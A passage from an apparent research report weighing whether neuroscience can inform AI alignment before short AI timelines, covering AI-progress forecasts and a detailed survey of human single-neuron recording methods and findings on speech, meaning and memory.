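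Even if knowledge of the brain arrives in time, it might not apply to language models. A human reward circuit responds to faces, touch and hormones, while a language model receives text and images and has no body to regulate. Someone would have to adapt the circuit's reward rule to a language model, and a rule that makes a growing child kind might not have the same effect on a system trained on the internet.

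Image-recognition networks are one precedent for a successful transfer. Zador and colleagues trace them back to David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel's work on the visual cortex. The engineers who built the networks borrowed a simple principle, that early stages detect small features and later stages combine them, and they didn't need a wiring map to do it. This suggests that findings about the brain's algorithms are easier to transfer than findings about its cells. But the transfer took about twenty years, from Hubel and Wiesel's description of the relevant cells around 1960 to Kunihiko Fukushima's publication of the first such network in 1980. Today's engineers could test an idea much faster, though somebody would still have to recognise it as worth testing. Zador and colleagues complain that useful biological findings go unused for years because the people able to implement them do not see their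 significance.

A more serious objection, supported by the same history, is that neuroscience has mostly made AI more capable. Zador and colleagues want neuroscience to keep doing this by giving machines better control of bodies, continual learning and lower energy use. McCay warns that brain-inspired designs could need less data and energy, allowing more companies and countries to build frontier models. Regulators would then have more developers to watch. *Cause Area* adds that nobody can be confident in advance that a given discovery would help safety more than capability.

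Some kinds of knowledge are more dangerous than others. Knowing how the cortex learns from so few examples would help anyone trying to build a more powerful system. Knowing why people care about one another is more relevant to a system's goals than to its ability to achieve them, although better rewards could also make an autonomous agent more useful. The danger also depends on how quickly existing AI methods improve. While they are improving quickly, ideas from the brain are unlikely to speed up progress much. If they stalled, developers would have more time to use brain science for safety, but also a stronger reason to use it for capability.

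### The pace of AI in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's "time horizon". This is how long a skilled person would need to complete tasks at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models have reached 27 hours, up from about one hour in March 2025.

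The trend in AI time horizons is more robust than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do each task. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons too high or too low by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, so models could cross that range quickly without improving much. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises fairly steadily with task length, and the current models' horizons are well above that.

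Other evidence points to a recent acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined internal data at Anthropic, a leading AI company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI doing part of the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that at OpenAI, another leading company, models' error in predicting a fixed set of the company's own code has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years, though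 this is only one measure on one kind of text.

Benchmarks also overstate what models do in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates derived from METR's data with figures OpenAI and Google have published about their internal AI use. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths estimated from METR's data were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's, and the gap was growing. Models are also weaker on tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing what to research next is also hard to check automatically, so it may hold back the automation of AI research for longer than coding does.

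Forecasters have nevertheless mostly underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of results. Todd had forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) describes Cotra's January forecast that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, up from five, and the forecast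 already looked too cautious.

The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

The AI Futures Project's timelines are near the short end of current forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI to become so good at AI research in 2027 that a company would choose it over a team of the best human researchers, unless someone deliberately slows development. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given a 50% chance of reaching the AI research milestone before 2029. METR's report on Anthropic was the largest single reason for the change, so the new forecast depends heavily on evidence that readers cannot see.

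An earlier calculation gave a longer timeline. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario *AI 2027*, a figure they later revised to 75%. At 65%, AI would go from fully automating coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, between late 2027 and mid-2029. Before counting any help from AI itself, they expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay this somewhat.

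Many neuroscientists plan over longer timescales. Zador and colleagues describe a coarse digital twin of the mouse brain as feasible within five years, a primate one within ten and a human one within twenty. They say their programme will be needed whether current AI methods plateau in three years or in fifteen.

### Two deadlines

To see how far these disagreements move the date, suppose that outside research loses most of its influence on AI once models can do a working year of research or engineering, about 2,000 hours, without help. No one has established that threshold, but doubling it would add only one doubling time. Models start from 27 hours, so they need a little over six doublings to reach 2,000, plus about five more if the gap that Naam found applies in full. METR currently estimates a doubling time of 3.6 months, and the average from 2019 to 2025 that Cotra describes is roughly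 seven months.

| Starting point | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours, as on METR's tasks | Autumn 2028 | Mid-2030 |
| About 45 minutes, allowing for the gap in real work | Spring 2030 | Mid-2033 |

These dates and the forecasts suggest two deadlines. The three-year window closes at the end of 2029, which covers both the fastest of the four cases and the late end of Lifland and Kokotajlo's range. The ten-year window closes at the end of 2036, which covers the slowest case and leaves about three years for unforeseen obstacles.

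If the forecast for 2027 is right, even the three-year window is too long. But a shorter window would not help anyone choose between methods, because hardly any project that began now could produce a new explanation within a year. With so little time, only existing findings could affect AI development, unless governments or companies slowed it down.

A discovery must also arrive well before the deadline to be useful. Other laboratories must first confirm it. Someone must then turn it into a training objective or a design, try it on small models, check whether it still works on large ones, and persuade a company to adopt it. These steps could easily take a year. Once a company has handed much of the design of new models to AI, that AI's motives will influence later models, and correcting those motives may be much harder than getting them right beforehand. So a project aimed at the three-year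 window should have its main results by the end of 2028. Marblestone and Payne's mapping plan would miss that date even if it had started at the beginning of 2027, because it would label the reward circuits during 2029 and invite safety researchers to search them in 2030.

A deliberate slowdown would extend both windows. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and a pause of several years could allow enough time for slower projects such as brain mapping. The workshop's participants thought financial incentives would make such coordination difficult. Funders who expect a pause can reasonably favour slower, more thorough methods, while those who don't should prefer methods that produce usable results along the way.

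Some knowledge would still be useful after a deadline has passed. If people keep control of advanced AI, they will continue to build new systems and decide what those systems should value, and a sound account of human judgement could help with both. Medicine would benefit in any case. By then AI might analyse brain data far faster than people can, but it would still need recordings from living brains, and some of those take years to collect. Well-preserved tissue and long recordings from patients could therefore be worth collecting even if nobody can explain them before 2037. None of this would help if the first very capable systems had goals that people could no longer correct.

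## Electrodes that record single neurons in people

Recording the spikes of individual neurons in people requires electrodes in or on the brain. Because placing them is risky, researchers do this only in patients who are having brain surgery anyway and in paralysed volunteers, according to the Simons Foundation's *Cracking the Neural Code in Humans* (2022). The volunteers take part in trials of brain-computer interfaces, systems that turn brain activity into commands for a device such as a cursor or a speech synthesiser. A surgical patient may provide ten minutes of recording and a trial participant several years.

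### From a voltage to a neuron

An electrode's contact is a small patch of bare conductor that measures the voltage of the surrounding fluid against a reference elsewhere, often a needle in the scalp. A nearby neuron's spike disturbs this voltage, and the disturbance shrinks quickly with distance. *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* (Rey, Pedreira and Quian Quiroga, 2015) groups neurons by their distance from the contact. Within about 50 micrometres, their spikes are usually large and distinctive enough to assign to individual neurons. Out to about 140 micrometres, spikes still stand out from the noise but look too alike to separate, so researchers group them as multi-unit activity. Neurons further away add only background noise.

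Spike sorting is the process of separating this mixture into neurons. The software first filters the recording, typically keeping frequencies between 300 and 3,000 cycles a second, which removes the slow field potentials. It then marks every moment at which the voltage crosses a threshold, usually three to five times the noise level. An ordinary standard deviation would count the spikes themselves as noise and set the threshold too high, so many programs estimate the noise from the median instead:

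*σ* = median(|*x*|) / 0.6745

Here *x* is the filtered voltage and *σ* is the estimated noise level. Spikes take up so little of a recording that they barely affect the median. The divisor is needed because, in normally distributed noise, half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of zero.

Next, the software cuts out two or three milliseconds around each crossing and reduces the waveform to a few numbers that describe its shape. A common method, principal component analysis, finds the ways in which the waveforms vary most. But the waveforms of two neurons may differ only in a small detail, so some programs use wavelets, short oscillating curves that pick out such details better. The program then treats each spike's numbers as the coordinates of a point and searches for clusters of points, each of which ideally contains the spikes of one neuron.

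Researchers usually check the clusters by hand. A neuron needs a moment to recover after firing, so a cluster whose spikes often follow one another too closely must contain several cells. Rey and colleagues put the minimum gap at 2.5 milliseconds, while *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* uses one millisecond. Because standards differ, unit counts from different studies are only roughly comparable.

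Even careful spike sorting produces errors. *How many neurons can we see with current spike sorting algorithms?* describes a simulation in which an operator identified four single units, one of which was really three neurons. Software can also split one neuron into two, for instance when the electrode drifts and the spikes change shape. Neurons that fire rarely are easy to miss, and Rey and colleagues note that these include some of the cells involved in human memory. *Cluster tendency assessment in neuronal spike data* warns that sorting errors also distort estimates of how cells interact, because spikes assigned to the wrong neuron can create or hide correlations. Researchers need those correlations to work out a circuit from recordings.

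Spike sorting usually finds between one and six units per electrode. *Post-explant profiling of subcellular-scale carbon fiber intracortical electrodes and surrounding neurons* reports that this is at most a tenth of the neurons within 50 micrometres, and does not determine whether the rest are silent, dead or missed by the software. The earlier estimate for human cortex is only about 13 neurons within that distance, so the gap may be much smaller in people.

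### Microwires and Utah arrays

Some patients with severe epilepsy spend days in hospital with electrodes deep in the brain so that doctors can find where their seizures begin. Researchers can add a bundle of fine wires to the tip of such an electrode, a design called the Behnke-Fried electrode. The wires often reach the hippocampus and nearby structures, and the patients are awake and can work on tasks for hours. In *Brain-wide single-neuron bases of working memory for sounds in humans*, ten patients each had 4 to 12 of these electrodes. Each bundle contained eight insulated recording wires, 39 micrometres thick, which extended two to five millimetres beyond the tip.

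A bundle of eight wires records up to 2.7 neurons on average, and most often one or two, according to *High-density single-unit human cortical recordings using the Neuropixels probe* (Chung, Sellers and colleagues, 2022). At that rate, even a patient with twelve bundles would provide only about 30 neurons. Researchers therefore pool neurons from many patients, as Schonhaut and colleagues did. Pooling can show how common a kind of response is, but not how the cells work together.

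The Utah array is a square grid of 100 silicon needles, 400 micrometres apart, which reach 1.5 millimetres into the cortex, according to *Acute human brain responses to intracortical microelectrode arrays*. Each needle records only at its tip, so the array samples a flat sheet of cells instead of the full depth of the cortex. Chung and colleagues say it gives good recordings only some hours after insertion, but *Human acute microelectrode array recordings with broad cortical access* (Eisenkolb, Held and colleagues, 2023) reports reliable signals from flat arrays without a long wait. The array's main advantage is that it sits on the brain's surface and moves with the brain. According to The Transmitter's *Tracking single neurons in the human brain reveals new insight into language*, this keeps some cells in range for long periods, occasionally years. The array needs a cable through the skin.

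Until recently nobody knew how long these arrays typically last, because most reports covered one or two people. *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces* (Hahn, 2026), published in *Nature Medicine* in November, analysed 20 years of data from the BrainGate trials in the United States. The data cover 2,289 recording sessions with the first 14 participants, who had 20 arrays between them. On average, 35.6% of the electrodes (about 34 of the 96 on each array) recorded spikes. That share fell by only seven percentage points over recording periods of up to 7.3 years. The arrays lasted longer than those in earlier monkey studies, but nobody has established why.

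An array can last for years without working well. For nine participants with suitable data, the study calculated how clearly the recordings revealed intended cursor movements, as a signal-to-noise ratio. Eleven of 14 arrays gave useful signals throughout. The typical array reached about a third of the ratio that able-bodied people achieve with a computer mouse, and the best three reached 71% of it. The share of electrodes recording spikes accounted for only about half of the variation between arrays. The ratio also rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of electrodes, so each doubling added about the same amount. If this trend continued, the weaker arrays would need many orders of magnitude more electrodes to match a mouse, but that projection extends far beyond the 192 electrodes up to which the study could measure the trend.

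A single participant can still provide a great deal of data. Casey Harrell, who has the degenerative disease ALS, has four arrays with 256 electrodes in total. The Next Web's *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* reports that he used them to speak for more than 3,800 hours over two years, as long as 7,600 half-hour sessions in an operating theatre. He could do this because the trial took place in his home, according to NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026).

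Harrell's arrays are in the precentral gyrus, a strip of cortex that controls movement, including the movements of speech. Most long-term arrays are in such areas because the trials aim to restore movement or communication. Researchers can learn a great deal from recordings there about how the brain carries out an action, but probably less about why the person chose it. A trial that placed one extra array in an area involved in judgement would provide more data on those choices, but with surgical risk that the participant's treatment doesn't require.

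### Denser probes in the operating theatre

Neuropixels probes, which engineers first developed for small animals, combine contacts and electronics on one thin piece of silicon. The version surgeons first used in people has 960 contacts along a centimetre-long shank and can record from 384 of them at once. Surgeons often insert the probe into tissue they are about to remove, record for several minutes and withdraw it.

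The first attempts often failed. A team at Massachusetts General Hospital tried the probe in nine patients and succeeded in three, according to MLO's *High-resolution probe may help unlock secrets of brain function and neurological diseases*, but it recorded 202 neurons in one of the three. Chung and colleagues, at the University of California, San Francisco, obtained single units from 8 of their first 15 patients. Broken probes and electrical noise caused most of the failures. The 11 successful insertions produced 596 units, with 11 to 94 per insertion.

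Recording became much more reliable with practice. *Experience and safety of intraoperative Neuropixels* (Chung, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes 56 patients at the same university. The probes recorded no single neurons in 16% of cases, but all of these failures came within the first 20 cases. Three probes broke, and no patient had a complication. The technique has also spread beyond a few American hospitals. *A clinically integrated, frameless human Neuropixels workflow* (Layard Horsfall, Toma and colleagues, 2026) describes its use in six British patients who were having a shunt fitted to drain excess fluid from the brain, again without harm from the research. Shunt operations allow recordings from patients who have neither epilepsy nor a tumour.

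The brain moves with every heartbeat and breath. In the 2022 recordings by Chung and colleagues, it moved about 250 micrometres on average relative to the probe, while software can usually sort spikes only if the movement stays within about 50 micrometres. Recordings with more movement tended to yield fewer units, though with only 11 recordings the strength of that relationship is uncertain. Closely spaced contacts help because software can follow a neuron as it drifts from one contact to the next, although fast movements are harder to correct.

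A centimetre-long probe can't reach the hippocampus unless the surgeon first removes the cortex above it. *High-Density Multi-Depth Human Recordings Using 45 mm Long Neuropixels Probes* (Brown, Okorokova and colleagues, January 2026) describes the first human use of a longer probe designed for monkeys. It has 4,416 contacts but still records from only 384 at once. The team inserted it up to 41 millimetres deep in nine patients and recorded for 5 to 22 minutes, and no probe broke. The brain moved much less when they inserted the probe through a small hole in the skull instead of a large opening. During three operations to implant deep brain stimulators, they stimulated one side of the brain while recording from the other, which could help to test cause and effect.

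Only two of the nine patients were awake. All those with recordings from the hippocampus or the cingulate cortex, another deep target, were under general anaesthesia, so the team could play speech to them but couldn't ask them to remember or decide anything. The study shows that surgeons can reach these structures. Brown and colleagues detected neural activity in every patient but did not report how many neurons they recorded.

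Other teams have replaced stiff silicon with electrodes that bend with the brain. Wu, Yan and colleagues (2026, *Nature Communications*) used an ultra-flexible array called uFINE during surgery on 11 patients. They recorded 719 single units, up to 135 at once, and found that the array's flexibility reduced disturbance from the brain's pulsations. They averaged about 65 units per patient, compared with about 75 in the eight patients successfully recorded in the 2022 Neuropixels study. So far, flexibility seems to make recordings steadier without increasing the number of neurons recorded.

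Stable recording would matter most in an implant that stays in place. *Clinical translation of ultrasoft Fleuron™ probes* reports 18 months of single-unit recording in rodents, using a soft material that can carry up to 1,024 channels on one probe. Nobody has yet shown similar results in people for that long.

### Wireless implants and surface arrays

Neuralink sells no product yet but has built flexible electrodes into a fully implantable device. A robot sews 64 threads carrying 1,024 electrodes into the cortex. The implant has its own battery and sends data by radio, so no cable crosses the skin. The company reported 21 trial participants in January 2026. In the first participant, most of the threads slipped out of the brain within weeks, although he could still control a cursor with the rest.

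Access to the data is a bigger difficulty for research on cognition. According to The Transmitter, neither the device nor its recordings are available outside the company, surgeons appear to place it only in the hand and arm areas of the motor cortex, and nobody outside the company can tell how reliably the spikes it records represent single neurons. A funder could change the availability and placement without any new engineering.

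Paradromics, an American competitor, makes Connexus, an implant with 421 electrodes. Surgeons tested it for about 20 minutes during an epilepsy operation in 2025, and US regulators approved a long-term trial later that year, starting with two people. The evidence for the implant's durability comes from animals. Paradromics (2026) announced in October that similar electrodes had recorded stable signals for more than four years in two sheep. That is encouraging, but a company announcement about two sheep is much weaker evidence than BrainGate's records of 14 people.

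Surface arrays lie on the cortex without piercing it, but they sit further from most neurons and mainly record field potentials. Very small contacts can pick up some spikes from the shallowest cells, but not from deeper ones. One set of human recordings contained 229 probable single units. Precision Neuroscience's Layer 7 film, a surface array, has 1,024 contacts over about 1.5 square centimetres. Surgeons have laid it on the motor cortex of four patients during operations and used its signals to decode speech or cursor movements.

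Engineers at Columbia University have built a much denser surface device called BISC, a wireless chip about 50 micrometres thick that has 65,536 electrodes and can record from 1,024 of them at a time. The team published results from pigs and monkeys in December 2025 and said that short tests during human operations had begun. The chip could produce very detailed maps of field potentials, but its electrode count does not indicate how many neurons it could record.

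### Channels are not neurons

Developers usually advertise their devices by the number of electrodes or channels. An electrode is a physical contact, while a channel is a contact the device is recording from at a given moment. The number of neurons a device records depends on both, among other factors.

| Device | Recorded at once | Neurons obtained | Reach | Duration | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
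| Microwire bundle | 8 wires | Usually 1 or 2 | Deep structures | Days | Epilepsy patients in hospital |
| Utah array | 96 electrodes | Spikes on about 34 electrodes | 1.5 mm into cortex | Years | Mostly paralysed trial participants |
| Neuropixels, 10 mm | 384 of 960 contacts | About 54 on average; 202 in one early case | Full depth of cortex | Minutes | Surgical patients |
| Neuropixels, 45 mm | 384 of 4,416 contacts | No published count | About 4 cm | Minutes | Surgical patients |
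| Neuralink | 1,024 electrodes | No reliable public count | Motor cortex | Intended for years | Trial participants |
| Columbia's BISC | 1,024 of 65,536 electrodes | Mainly field potentials | Surface of cortex | Animal trials; brief human tests | Surgical patients so far |

A Neuropixels probe in a person records one unit for every seven channels on average, mostly because its contacts are so close together. In Chung and colleagues' recordings, a typical neuron appeared on 11 channels. This overlap makes spike sorting more accurate and makes it easier to correct for movement, but fitting more contacts into the same space will not increase the number of neurons proportionally. Spreading the contacts out reaches more tissue but makes sorting less accurate.

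Rodent experiments have done better. *Emerging Penetrating Neural Electrodes* describes a 1,024-channel implant, with electrodes a thousandth of a millimetre thick, that recorded 987 units from one cubic millimetre of a rat's brain. Another implant, with 1,930 channels, recorded 2,548 units in a mouse. An implant could hardly record as many units from the same volume of human cortex, where neurons are several times sparser than in a mouse's. A device for people would have to spread its contacts through more tissue.

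These electrodes do well on the second check in the test for a mechanism because they measure individual cells as fast as the cells signal. They help less in identifying the parts of a circuit. The shape of a spike gives some indication of the cell's type but not of its connections, and the electrodes record only the neurons that happen to lie beside the shank. The researchers who studied the fly's compass could film every cell in the ring, but in human cortex the cells that matter most to a computation may be a millimetre from the nearest contact.

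### Time and place

Surgeons usually allow about 30 minutes for research during an operation, including setup, so the recording itself is shorter. Brown and colleagues recorded for at most 22 minutes, and The Transmitter's *Probe captures neuronal conversations in people* describes a team with 15 minutes per operation. If each trial of a task takes five seconds, 15 minutes is enough for 180 trials. The typical unit in the 2022 San Francisco recordings fired about once a second, so it would produce about 800 spikes in that time, which researchers would have to divide among all the conditions they want to compare. This may be enough to find out which speech sounds a neuron responds to, but it is too little to watch someone learn a skill or to test several rival accounts of a decision.

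Researchers can't choose which brain region to record from. Microwires allow longer experiments, but doctors place them where they suspect seizures begin. Neuropixels probes used during brain surgery usually go into tissue that the surgeon plans to remove. In five of the eight San Francisco patients with successful recordings, that tissue was in the same fold of the temporal lobe. Some of the tissue is also close to a tumour or a source of seizures. Few patients need electrodes in the hypothalamus or brainstem, which Byrnes considers the source of innate rewards, so recordings there will probably remain rare however much electrodes improve.

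Studying patients also limits what the results can show. The patients may be taking drugs that alter brain activity, and most studies include fewer than thirty people. Researchers can partly address these problems by comparing patients with different illnesses and excluding neurons near the source of a patient's seizures. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus*, for example, none of the 21 patients had seizures that began in the hippocampus.

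### Damage and safety

Every penetrating electrode injures some tissue. In human cortex, *Acute human brain responses to intracortical microelectrode arrays* describes needle tracks filled with blood cells, immune cells moving towards the electrodes, and astrocytes (support cells) thickening around them. *Post-explant profiling* cites a finding that there were 60% fewer neurons within 50 micrometres of long-term implants, where electrodes can record cells best. The electrodes also decay. *Quantifying physical degradation alongside recording and stimulation* examined ten arrays removed from three people after 956 to 2,130 days and found that the metal tips and the silicon beneath them had eroded. The slow decline in the BrainGate arrays suggests that such damage doesn't usually end a recording within a few years, although it may help explain why some arrays perform much worse than others.

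Serious harm to participants seems uncommon. *Interim Safety Profile From the Feasibility Study of the BrainGate* reports a low rate of events causing death, permanently increased disability or removal of the device in the first year after surgery. It rates its evidence as Class IV, the weakest grade, which is normal for a study with no comparison group. Cumberlink reported in July 2026 that five people in Pittsburgh and Chicago who received stimulation through implants for a combined 27 years had no serious adverse events. With so few participants, these results can rule out only common dangers.

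In October, *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) reviewed the safety evidence for implants that pierce the cortex, lie on it or sit in one of the brain's veins, and found it too fragmented to compare them. The studies are small, measure exposure in different ways and sometimes count the same people twice. Few follow participants for long or examine devices after removal. Tu proposes that all trials collect a small common set of data, from before surgery until the implant is no longer in use, and advises against treating any type of implant as generally safe.

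Tu also counts it as a harm when participants lose abilities they have come to depend on. Harrell, for example, returned to full-time work with his implant. Replacing a working array like his with a denser one might let researchers record more neurons, but it would put such abilities at risk. The people who can provide the longest recordings may therefore have the most to lose from an upgrade.

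## What single-neuron recordings have shown about human thought

Even ten or fifteen minutes of recording can show what a human neuron responds to. In the past three years, researchers have found neurons whose firing depends on the sounds in a sentence, the meaning of a word, the grammar of a phrase the person is about to say, or a hidden rule the person has worked out. Most of the findings concern language and memory, with very few on motives or moral judgement, which would matter more for choosing an AI system's goals.

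### Sounds and planned words

Leonard, Gwilliams and colleagues (2023), in *Large-scale single-neuron speech sound encoding across the depth of human cortex*, placed Neuropixels probes in the superior temporal gyrus, a strip along the side of the brain that is critical for understanding speech. Eight patients, awake during surgery, listened to recorded sentences for a little over eight minutes. The team recorded from 685 neurons at nine sites, and 420 of them (61%) responded to the speech.

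Neurons that were sensitive to speech sounds responded to groups of sounds that the mouth makes in similar ways, such as the nasals *m* and *n*, rather than to single consonants or vowels. Others responded to pitch, stress or the start of a sentence. In the primary auditory cortex, neurons at different depths below the same point on the surface tend to respond most strongly to the same frequency. Each site in the superior temporal gyrus was also tuned mainly to one feature, but many of its neurons responded to others.

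For each neuron, the team built a model that predicted its firing from 44 properties of the speech. The predictions correlated with the real activity at 0.18 on average and 0.55 at best. A correlation of 0.18 accounts for about 3% of the variation in firing, and a correlation of 0.55 accounts for about 30%. No model could account for all of it, because neurons are noisy. But a neural network beat a linear model for most cells when both worked directly from the sound, so some of the missing variation must come from processing that a linear model can't describe.

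The patients could presumably understand speech without the recorded neurons, even though those neurons carried information about it. Surgeons were about to remove the tissue, and in all but one case they had first stimulated it and judged that it was not critical for language.

Khanna, Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Single-neuronal elements of speech production in humans*, recorded 272 neurons in the left prefrontal cortex of five people who were awake while surgeons implanted deep brain stimulators. The participants said 4,263 words in a task that required them to construct phrases rather than repeat what they heard. In the half second before a participant said a word, the firing of 47% of the neurons varied with the sounds in that word. A quarter of the neurons responded to particular syllables, and their firing differed between syllables made of the same sounds in a different order.

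Software then used the neurons' combined activity to predict the sounds in words it had not been trained on. According to The Transmitter, it chose correctly between words with and without a given sound about 75% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Its predictions were most accurate about 400 milliseconds before speech for morphemes (the meaningful parts of words, such as "re-" and "-ed"), about 200 milliseconds before for individual sounds, and about 70 milliseconds before for syllables.

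That order fits a theory from linguistics in which a speaker retrieves the parts of a word, then its sounds, and then divides the sounds into syllables. The support is tentative, since the timing of the syllable peak has a standard error of 62 milliseconds. The brain also may not work out a feature at the moment when it is easiest to decode. Khanna and colleagues could not tell whether the brain stores ready-made syllables or assembles them each time. They found that speaking and listening mostly involve different cells. Of 126 neurons tested in both conditions, 37 responded selectively to sounds the person heard, but only 10 did so for both heard and planned sounds.

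### Meaning and grammar

*Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* (Jamali, Grannan and colleagues, 2024) searched the same part of the prefrontal cortex for neurons that respond to what words mean. The researchers recorded 287 neurons in 13 people listening to sentences. To measure meaning, they represented each word as a list of 300 numbers derived from a large collection of English text, so that words used in similar contexts had similar lists. An algorithm then sorted the words into nine categories, including actions, food and animals.

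Forty-eight neurons (17%) responded selectively to one or more categories. A decoder using these cells picked the right category for 36% of words, compared with 11% by chance. The neurons distinguished "sun" from "son" more sharply than they distinguished different-sounding words with related meanings, so the sound of a word did not explain the result. Context also affected selectivity, which fell from 0.34 to 0.19 on a scale from zero to one when participants heard the same words in a random order. That comparison used only nine neurons, from the smaller set of recordings made with tungsten electrodes, but selectivity also fell in the Neuropixels recordings, though by less.

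Context may explain more of the decoder's accuracy than is apparent from the overall figure. The decoder was right 26% of the time for the most predictable tenth of words, but only 10% of the time, no better than chance, for the least predictable tenth. People also understand surprising words, so these neurons' activity may partly reflect what the listener expects to hear. However, the analysis covered only the period from 100 to 500 milliseconds after each word began, and neurons might encode the meaning of a surprising word later. Jamali and colleagues say that nobody knows how the brain combines such responses into the meaning of a sentence.

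*Mapping the neuronal building blocks of human language with language models* (Cai, Kfir and colleagues, 2026) recorded 579 neurons in the frontal and temporal lobes of eight epilepsy patients as they composed their own sentences in conversations about subjects such as their health, feelings and opinions. The patients spoke 10,460 words in 1,895 sentences over 14 sessions. Software labelled each word's part of speech, its grammatical links to other words, and how deeply it was nested in the sentence. In "The dog that chased the cat slept", for example, "cat" is more deeply nested than "slept".

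According to Dolan's *Neuroscience breakthrough uses AI to uncover the cellular building blocks of human speech* (2026), about 9% of the recorded neurons favoured a part of speech, 16% responded to a word's depth, and 10% responded to its links to other words, such as whether it would be a subject or an object. Only about 2% responded to both grammar and meaning. Responses were stronger in the left hemisphere, but the cells were scattered across both lobes.

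Cai and colleagues used a large language model to represent how the preceding words change a word's meaning. These representations predicted the neurons' firing, most accurately about a second before the person said the word, using up to five earlier words. The predictions failed when the researchers gave the model randomly swapped sentences or meaningless substitutes, which is good evidence that the neurons' activity depends on context. The evidence is less clear about which feature of the context a given neuron's activity reflects, because in free conversation a word's grammatical role tends to vary with its position, length and predictability.

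Mass General Brigham's *Researchers Find Individual Neurons That Capture the Building Blocks of Human Speech* (2026) concludes that human neurons and large language models process language in similar ways. *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (2026) also argues that the two may have arrived at a similar strategy, in which many units together represent a word and its context. But a model can predict neural activity simply because both carry information about the same words. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* attributes most of the match between language models and brain scans to word meanings and little to grammar. *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations of sentence meaning* identifies a failure with word order, which distinguishes "dog bites man" from "man bites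 dog". The match is therefore better evidence of shared information than of shared processing.

Single-neuron recordings also show details that coarser methods would miss. Dolan reports that at many sites, the local field potential reflected one feature of language while a neuron at the same spot reflected another. Leonard and colleagues' results are more encouraging for coarser methods. In one patient, fast activity recorded from the surface of the cortex had an average correlation of about 0.5 with neurons at all depths. A surface recording may thus capture the overall activity of a patch of cortex but not the different roles of its neurons.

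### Memory

The best-known finding from single-neuron recordings in humans is the concept cell, a neuron that fires for different photographs of one person or object and for the written or spoken name. These cells are usually in or near the hippocampus. Arruda and Quian Quiroga (2026), in *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory*, describe them as building blocks for memories of events. *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons* (2024) reports that a cell selective for a noun fired again when the patient read a pronoun that referred to it. Concept cells also reactivate during sleep, but *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* concludes that this reactivation reflects what a memory contained and not the order of events.

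A memory must also connect a person or object with its context. The brain might have a separate neuron, or group of neurons, for each combination, as recordings in rodents suggest. Or some neurons might represent the person or object and others the context, with the two groups firing together. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, using recordings of 3,109 neurons from 16 patients. In each trial, patients were given a question, such as "Bigger?" or "Like better?", and then two pictures to compare.

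The picture affected the firing of 597 neurons and the question affected that of 200, but only 50 responded to specific combinations of the two. The number of picture neurons is inflated because the team had chosen pictures known to excite some cells. The scarcity of combination neurons is more informative and favours the second theory. After the pairings, the firing of picture neurons in the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the hippocampus's input, predicted the firing of question neurons in the hippocampus tens of milliseconds later. One group could be driving the other, or both could be receiving input from a third.

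*Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses in the medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) also found that context had little influence on such cells. The dispute continues, though, because other recordings have revealed hippocampal neurons that seem to represent whole episodes.

The question "Like better?", which asked patients to choose between two pictures, was the closest any of these experiments came to a value judgement. Bausch and colleagues could decode from the neurons that a patient was answering this question, but they did not design the experiment to explain why the patient preferred one picture to the other.

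### Inferring a hidden rule

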